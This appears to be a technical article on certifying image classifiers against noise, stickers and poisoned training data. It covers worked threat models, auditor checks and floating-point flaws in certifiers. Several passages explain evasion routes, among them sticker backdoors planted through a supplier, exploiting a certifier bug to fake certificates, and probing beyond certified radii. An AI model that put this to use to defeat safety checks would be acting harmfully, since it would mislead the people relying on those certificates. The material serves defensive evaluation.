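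The ranking changes again when the noise is stronger than in training. At a noise level of 0.12, the network trained on random perturbations keeps the right label in 70.5% of draws on images it classifies correctly without noise, compared with 94.9% for the network trained adversarially with PGD. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives 66% and 80%. Training on noise is therefore a good choice if the noise level is known, but adversarial training is safer if the level might be four times higher.

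Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a training objective from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They state the bound with an entropy and a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but these terms cancel and leave

p(x) ≥ 1 − E[L]/c,

where E[L] is the average cross-entropy under the noise and c is the smallest loss of any misclassified perturbation. This is Markov's inequality. Since c is at least 0.69, an average loss of 0.0069 would prove that at most 1% of the noise causes errors. Raising the bound by lowering E[L] amounts to training on the average loss under noise.

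The implemented algorithm is closer to adversarial training. It uses a noisy gradient search to find one damaging perturbation per image, then gives slightly less weight to those with very high losses. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, replacing PGD training with this algorithm raised probabilistic robustness from 95.3% to 95.5% at a noise scale of 0.1 and from 77.0% to 80.6% at 0.2, but lowered accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. This is a poor tradeoff unless the noise is strong and no attacker is expected.

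### The distribution is a choice

A probabilistic guarantee covers only the stated noise distribution, and small departures from it can matter. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and measured 57% accuracy under severe Gaussian noise. Saving the noisy images as compressed JPEG files reduced accuracy to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference. The same training raised average accuracy across five severities of Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

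Wang and colleagues therefore replace the single distribution with a set of them and take the worst:

min over distributions ω in the set of P over δ ~ ω of [ f(x + δ) = y ].

This value is at most the probabilistic robustness for any one distribution in the set, and at least the worst-case robustness. If the set includes distributions that always return the same perturbation, the value equals worst-case robustness, because one of them always returns the attacker's best choice.

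To search for a bad distribution, they train a mixture of Gaussians to lower the classifier's margins, then measure accuracy by sampling from it. For one CIFAR-10 network and perturbations of at most 16/255, the shares of correct predictions that survive are:

| Source of the perturbations | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Learned noise that depends on picture and label | 76.3% |
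| Learned noise that depends on the label only | 64.9% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

All five rows describe the same network and the same ball, so a robustness figure with no distribution attached could be almost anything.

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, which is true compared with uniform noise, but it is an upper bound on the minimum they define and so can't serve as a certificate. Noise that may depend on both the picture and the label can ignore the picture, so its true minimum can't be higher than the minimum for noise that depends only on the label. The measured minimum for the first kind is higher, 76.3% against 64.9%, so the search missed worse distributions.

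Simpler extensions do keep the proof:

- List every plausible noise distribution, bound the failure rate under each by sampling, and report the highest bound. This also covers every mixture of the listed distributions, because a mixture's failure rate is a weighted average. For 20 distributions, about 6,000 draws from each without a failure bound them all below 0.1% with 95% confidence.
- If the real noise produces no set of perturbations more than k times as often as the tested noise, its failure rate is at most k times as high. With k = 5, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%.
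- If a share η of the perturbations may come from somewhere else entirely, add η to the bound, as for contaminated test inputs.

None of these helps against an attacker who picks one perturbation and uses it every time. That perturbation may have probability zero under the tested noise, in which case no finite k applies and η would have to be 1.

### Where each guarantee fits

An attacker with access to the classifier doesn't sample perturbations at random, and the probabilistic framework has no good answer to this objection. Wang and colleagues point out that some unsophisticated attackers do rely on random noise, but even they can try repeatedly. If the failure rate is 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

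Even without an attacker, noise gives a system many chances to fail, so the tolerable failure rate should depend on how often the system runs and on the consequences of a single error. At 30 images a second, if the noise is independent between images, a failure rate of 0.1% means an error about every 33 seconds, and a rate of one in a million means an error about every nine hours.

| Situation | Suitable guarantee |
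|---|---|
| Known noise on many different pictures, where the total number of errors matters | Random-corruption accuracy |
| Known noise on a particular picture or scene, where repeated errors matter | Probabilistic robustness with a stated ρ |
| Noise that differs between devices or conditions | The highest failure bound over a list of distributions |
| Somebody can choose the perturbation | A worst-case certificate for what they can change |

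The intermediate losses aren't in the table because they are mainly used for training. A network trained with CVaR needs the same tests as any other network.

Some systems face both noise and an attacker. A roadside camera adds sensor noise to every picture, and somebody may put a sticker on the sign. The masking certificate for stickers doesn't cover this directly, because its proof assumes that everything outside the sticker stays unchanged. The owner can instead add random noise to the clean picture many times and check all 666 pairs of masks on each noisy copy. If 3,000 copies all pass, the owner can be 95% confident that, for at least 99.9% of noise draws, no sticker of the assumed size can change the label. The check takes about two million predictions per picture.

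## Writing the claim and checking it

Whoever writes the claim has to name the corruptions it covers and give a reason to believe that real corruptions will fall within that set. That reason depends on facts about cameras, vandals and suppliers, which a proof about the network cannot establish.

### A road-sign classifier

Suppose a city wants cameras that read road signs. It buys 40,000 training pictures, 2,000 from each of 20 suppliers, and trains one network on each supplier's pictures. The 20 networks vote on every picture the cameras take. To resist stickers, the system repeats this vote under each of 36 masks and settles disagreements by the PatchCleanser rules described earlier. Saxena and colleagues tested this mask design on traffic signs, but the other figures in this example are illustrative.

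| Threat | What may change | Assumed limit | Evidence for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every value, at random | Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 | Repeated night exposures of a fixed chart |
| Sticker | One region, in any way | An upright square of 20 by 20 pixels in a picture of 128 by 128 | None that binds a vandal |
| Bad supplier | All 2,000 pictures from one supplier | One supplier out of 20 | Contracts and signed delivery records |

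A vehicle passes many different signs, so random-corruption accuracy is a suitable measure for the noise. The testers should add the noise before the camera's JPEG compression, because Ford and colleagues found that compressing noisy images can ruin the accuracy of a network trained on noise.

To be usable, the sticker limit has to be converted from pixels into centimetres. If a sign 60 cm across fills the picture, each pixel covers about 0.47 cm and 20 pixels cover 9.4 cm. Blur and resizing may spread the sticker's edges by a pixel on each side, which leaves 8.4 cm for the sticker itself. A square sticker turned by 45° needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide as its side, so its side can be at most 5.9 cm. Maintenance records might show that 95% of past stickers were smaller than this, but a vandal who reads the claim can bring a larger one, so the size limit is a condition of the claim and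 not a finding.

When the threat is a supplier, it matters who can corrupt the data as well as how much. If the city had divided the pictures by their pixel sums, as Levine and Feizi do, one supplier's 5% of the pictures could have reached all 20 networks, and no certificate would have been possible. With one network per supplier, a bad supplier controls only one vote, so nothing it delivers can change a label that leads by at least three votes. This guarantee fails if two suppliers resell pictures from the same source, or if all the networks start from weights pretrained on one supplier's data.

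The city then tests the whole system on 2,000 labelled pictures:

| Threat | What each picture has to pass | Pictures that pass | Lower bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The system labels one noisy copy correctly | 1,860 | 91% |
| Sticker | The vote is right under all 666 pairs of masks | 1,040 | 50% |
| Bad supplier | The vote is right by at least three under all 36 masks | 1,700 | 83% |
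| Sticker and bad supplier together | The vote is right by at least three under all 666 pairs | 880 | 42% |

The last column allows for sampling error, on the assumption that the test pictures are a random sample of what the cameras will see. Each bound has a 5% risk of being too high, so the chance that all four are valid is at least 80%. The city can now write its claims:

- "With 95% confidence, the system labels at least 91% of pictures correctly under fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02, averaged over pictures and noise."
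- "With 95% confidence, at least 50% of clean pictures have a correct label that no single sticker can change, if the sticker fits in an upright square of 20 by 20 pixels. The claim does not cover larger stickers or a second sticker."
- "With 95% confidence, at least 83% of pictures would get the correct label whatever any one of the 20 suppliers had delivered, provided that no two suppliers share a source."

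In the sticker and supplier claims, the confidence level applies only to how the test pictures were chosen, and the proof for each picture that passes is exact. The noise claim includes no proof about any single picture.

The fourth row of the table needs its own test, which requires the correct label to lead by at least three votes under every pair of masks. The vote then stays right under every pair whatever one supplier does, so the sticker proof holds for the corrupted system too. Suppose instead that the correct label leads by at least three votes under each single mask, but by only 11 to 9 under one pair. The picture passes the sticker test and the supplier test, but a bad supplier can still turn the 11 to 9 into a tie, and the sticker proof then no longer applies. The fourth-row test covers a backdoor in which a supplier plants a trigger and an accomplice puts it on the sign as a sticker.

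The price is considerable. Every prediction takes at least 36 × 20 = 720 network runs, and each network learns from only 2,000 pictures.

### An upload filter

Now consider a website that blocks uploads of 1,000 banned pictures. The attacker sends a file and controls every pixel, so they can make any change inside a norm ball, but they can also make changes outside it. Covering the outer five pixels on each side of a 224 by 224 photograph with a grey frame changes 13,140 values. If each changes by 0.5, the ℓ2 distance is about 57 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5 (about 128/255), yet the banned content remains clearly visible. The attacker can also mirror the picture, and try again whenever the filter blocks an attempt.

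A vandal faces practical limits, such as the size of a sticker that goes unnoticed. A limit of 2/255 on the uploader would describe only what the certifier can prove. Mangal and colleagues mention a similar attack, in which web content made an ad blocker treat an advertisement as neutral.

A norm-ball certificate still supports a narrow claim here. With illustrative numbers, it might read, "For 700 of the 1,000 listed pictures, the filter blocks every copy that differs by at most 2/255 in each value." This rules out one easy attack on those pictures. It doesn't limit the share of banned uploads that get through, and an attacker who knows which 300 pictures lack a certificate can start with those.

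### Checks for an auditor

An auditor who receives a certificate can ask five questions before reading the proof.

1. Which model does it cover? With randomized smoothing, the certificate covers the vote and not the base network, so the product has to run the vote. A network certified with 32-bit weights and shipped with 8-bit weights is also a different model.
2. Which inputs did the tester use? They should play no part in choosing the model, and there should be enough of them. Mangal and colleagues note that smoothing methods are typically tested on 1% of the ImageNet validation set, which is 500 pictures. A certified accuracy of 50% then has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.
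3. Did the vendor fix the norm and radius in advance? The best figures at different radii can belong to different classifiers, as they do in Cohen and colleagues' results, and then no single product offers them all. If the attacker's norm differs from the certificate's, the auditor should also see the converted radius.
4. How often does the system abstain? Suppose it declines to answer on 300 of 1,000 pictures and gets 665 of the other 700 right. A vendor could advertise 95% accuracy, although the system labels only 66.5% of the pictures correctly.
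5. Does one certificate cover attacks in combination? Two separate ones don't, as the city's 11-to-9 vote shows.

Cullen and colleagues add that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because a picture might have none of the test set's other clean pictures within that distance, or almost all of them. They also want vendors to report memory, running time and how much of the work can run in parallel. Smoothing runs the network many times but can spread those runs over many processors, while bound propagation may need more memory than one processor has.

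### Can an attacked picture hold a certificate?

When a classifier is in use, nobody knows whether someone has already altered an incoming picture. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacked picture can receive a certificate just as a clean one can, and conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether the picture is clean. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from the picture received to the nearest change of label, and the classifier may already be mislabelling that picture.

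Mangal and colleagues describe a system that classifies a picture only if the picture has a certificate at a fixed radius r, and otherwise abstains. They prove that no picture it classifies is an adversarial example.

The two results differ in what they assume about the attacker. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and labels positive inputs "stop" and negative inputs "yield". A stop sign sits at 0.3, and an attacker moves it by 0.8 to −0.5. The classifier now gives the wrong label with a certified radius of 0.5. The certificate is valid because every input within 0.5 of −0.5 also gets "yield".

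The certified radius of 0.5 at −0.5 has to be smaller than the attacker's move of 0.8, because the original input lies 0.8 away and has a different label. If the system requires a radius of 0.8, it abstains. For the same reason, if the system labels the original correctly, an attacker limited to moves of length r can't produce a wrong label with a certificate of radius r.

| What one assumes | What a certificate of radius r on the received picture establishes |
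|---|---|
| Nothing about the attacker | Every input within r of the received picture gets the same label |
| The attacker moved the original by at most r | The original had the same label |
| The same, and the system was right about the original | The label is right, unless the attack changed the true label |

Cullen and colleagues accept the second row, since they write that predictions stay constant if the attacker keeps within the certified norm and size. Mangal and colleagues' phrase "not an adversarial example" means only that the attack did not change the label. The picture may still be altered, and the label may be a mistake the system would have made anyway. For the upload filter, whose attacker has no limit, only the first row applies.

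Certifying pictures during use also takes computing time. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing and most other methods too slow to run on every incoming picture, and recommend Lipschitz networks. They report that smoothing certificates usually need at least 99.9% confidence to enter a public ranking. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes about 2.6 million a day, so 99.9% confidence still allows up to about 2,600 invalid certificates a day on average.

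#### What a missing certificate means

Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable information a system can act on. Mangal and colleagues warn that a failed check guarantees nothing, and I think they are right. An incomplete method can fail to certify an unaltered picture even when the classifier is robust around it, so a missing certificate is a reason to ask a person, not evidence of an attack.

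Attackers can force a Lipschitz network to abstain, as they can with smoothing, but a move of length r lowers the certified radius by at most r. A picture with a certified radius of at least 2r therefore still passes a check at r after the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of pictures at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Because 108 is more than twice 36, at least 55.8% of all the pictures would keep their correct label and still pass a check at 36/255 after any attack of that size.

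#### How certificates can help an attacker

Cullen and colleagues argue, citing their earlier work, that certificates give attackers useful information. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 0.5 knows that the label doesn't change within that distance, so they can search only beyond it. If the system reports a radius for every query, they can do this again at each new point. Cullen and colleagues therefore think that only people with trusted access to the model should see its certificates.

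This doesn't invalidate any certificate, because the attacker learns only which perturbations will fail. But it makes attacks outside the certified radius easier to find, which matters most where nothing limits the attacker to that radius. The city can publish its overall percentages and keep the list of uncertified signs private.

### How much depends on the random seed

Two networks with the same design, data and settings can still differ, because a random seed determines choices such as the initial weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed changes the share of images certified as robust. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on NASA images of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST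 or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, on the first 100 test images from each dataset, for up to five minutes per image.

| Data set | ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
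| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars pictures, but the best and worst MNIST networks were 83 points apart in certified share.

The choice of radius partly explains the spread, which is real but much smaller when expressed as a radius. On MNIST, the mean certified share falls by about 30 points for each extra 0.001 of radius, so two networks whose typical certified radii differ by 0.001, or about 14%, would differ by about 30 points in this table.

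On the Mars pictures, the small sample may explain much of the spread. If each of the 100 pictures gained or lost its certificate independently from seed to seed, the standard deviation could reach 5 points, and it was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii tested. Le and Cao also split the 100 pictures into halves and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell to 0.31 on the Mars pictures, so a network that did well on one half often had no advantage on the other.

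Le and Cao then looked at 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.0 and 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval. All these gains are smaller than the largest standard deviations in the table. But their own experiments used ordinary training and very small radii, while most of the 11 papers studied networks built or trained for certification. Such networks may vary much less, so although the comparison shows that a single training run per method is weak evidence, it doesn't show that the published gains are noise.

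The number of runs a claim needs depends on the spread across seeds. If the standard deviation is s and each method gets n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). With s = 11.8, a gain of 4 points needs 70 runs per method to reach two standard errors. With s = 1, one run each is enough, though s can't be estimated from one run. De Palma's gain of 0.9 points at 2/255 was an average over six runs. If both methods had six runs, s must be below about 0.8 for the gain to exceed two standard errors.

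A certificate covers one network with fixed weights, so variance between seeds can't invalidate it. But if the city retrains its networks, it needs new certificates, and the percentages may change. Le and Cao also object to picking the seed with the best certified result. That seems harmless to me if the city then measures certified accuracy on fresh pictures.

### When rounding breaks the proof

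Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Consider a classifier that returns A if the score

(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5

is positive, and B otherwise. For x = 1 the exact score is 0.5, so the label should be A. The computer gets −0.5 and returns B. A certifier is *floating-point unsound* if such errors can make it issue a certificate that is false.

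Ordinary networks rarely mix numbers of such different sizes, but errors do occur. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed around floating-point errors, on which verification tools gave wrong verdicts 3% of the time. They also cite the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, where the same verification could give different results on different hardware.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a more extreme case in Leino and colleagues' published certifier for Lipschitz networks. They built a network with two weights of about 10⁻³⁸, one positive and one negative. Its Lipschitz constant is tiny but not zero. Squaring numbers of this size in 32-bit arithmetic gives zero, and the certifier reported a constant of zero. It then certified every output at every radius, even for an input exactly on the decision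 boundary.

They also found two programming errors in the same certifier, which have nothing to do with the limits of floating-point arithmetic:

- A small number added to avoid division by zero made the certifier underestimate the Lipschitz constants of layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network, repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which hardly changes what the network computes. The certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test pictures it had certified.
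- The certifier approved any output in which all the classes had equal scores. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie.

A supplier could use the first error to sell a fragile network with an impressive certificate, so a buyer should run a certifier that they choose themselves and also attack the certified pictures. One successful attack within the certified radius proves the certificate false.

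#### A certifier with a proof of its own

The published certifier also had a design weakness. It used *power iteration* to estimate how much each layer can stretch a vector. This method repeatedly applies the layer to a trial vector, and its estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues instead use *Gram iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies the weight matrix by its own transpose and approaches the true value from above.

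Take a layer that doubles the first of two values and leaves the second unchanged, so the true stretch is 2:

| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping power iteration at step 0 would overstate the radius by 26%. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the certificate weaker.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code itself. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and adds an allowance for the error whenever it rounds them. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

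| Data set | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Change from the unverified certifier | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.40% | −0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.1% | 0.25 | 79.54% | −0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 35.95% | −0.22 points | 19 hours |

After this preparation, certifying a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds. On the same network, using the verified code barely reduces certified accuracy. The restriction to simple networks reduces it far more, because the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. The much larger network of Hu and colleagues certifies more than twice as many CIFAR-10 images at the same radius, but its certification code has not been proved correct.

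As Tobler and colleagues acknowledge, even the verified certifier leaves one gap, because its proof describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Engineers can close this gap if they show that rounding changes each score by at most e throughout the ball, and then certify only labels whose exact score exceeds every other exact score by more than 2e everywhere in it.

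### What the standards ask for

The US standards agency NIST publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks meant to give other standards a common language. It covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on classifiers and other predictive systems, according to the OECD, and it pairs each category with countermeasures and their limitations. The city's stickers count as evasion and its bad supplier as poisoning. Sensor noise isn't an attack, so the claim has to describe it separately. NIST calls the report voluntary guidance, so it can't oblige a provider to adopt or even state a particular threat model.

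The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), sets out how to choose and apply formal methods in three steps. The assessor describes the system in a mathematical model, defines the requirement mathematically, and then uses a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Neither the scope nor the introduction names a norm, a radius or an attacker, so whoever defines the requirement must choose the threat model. The introduction does include an ℓ0 question, whether changing an arbitrary pixel can change the label "car", but only as an illustration.

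Two of the standard's definitions are useful for writing claims. *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and *sensitivity* is the extent to which it varies. A claim about sensitivity should quote the definition and not the note beneath it, which reverses the definition by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. The note is correct in the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022).

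The standard also defines the *domain*, the set of possible inputs, by measurable attributes. Its face detection example requires faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. The city can describe its test pictures similarly, for instance as signs at least 128 pixels wide and seen from at most 30° to the side. The threat model then states how much an attacker or the camera may change a picture from that domain.
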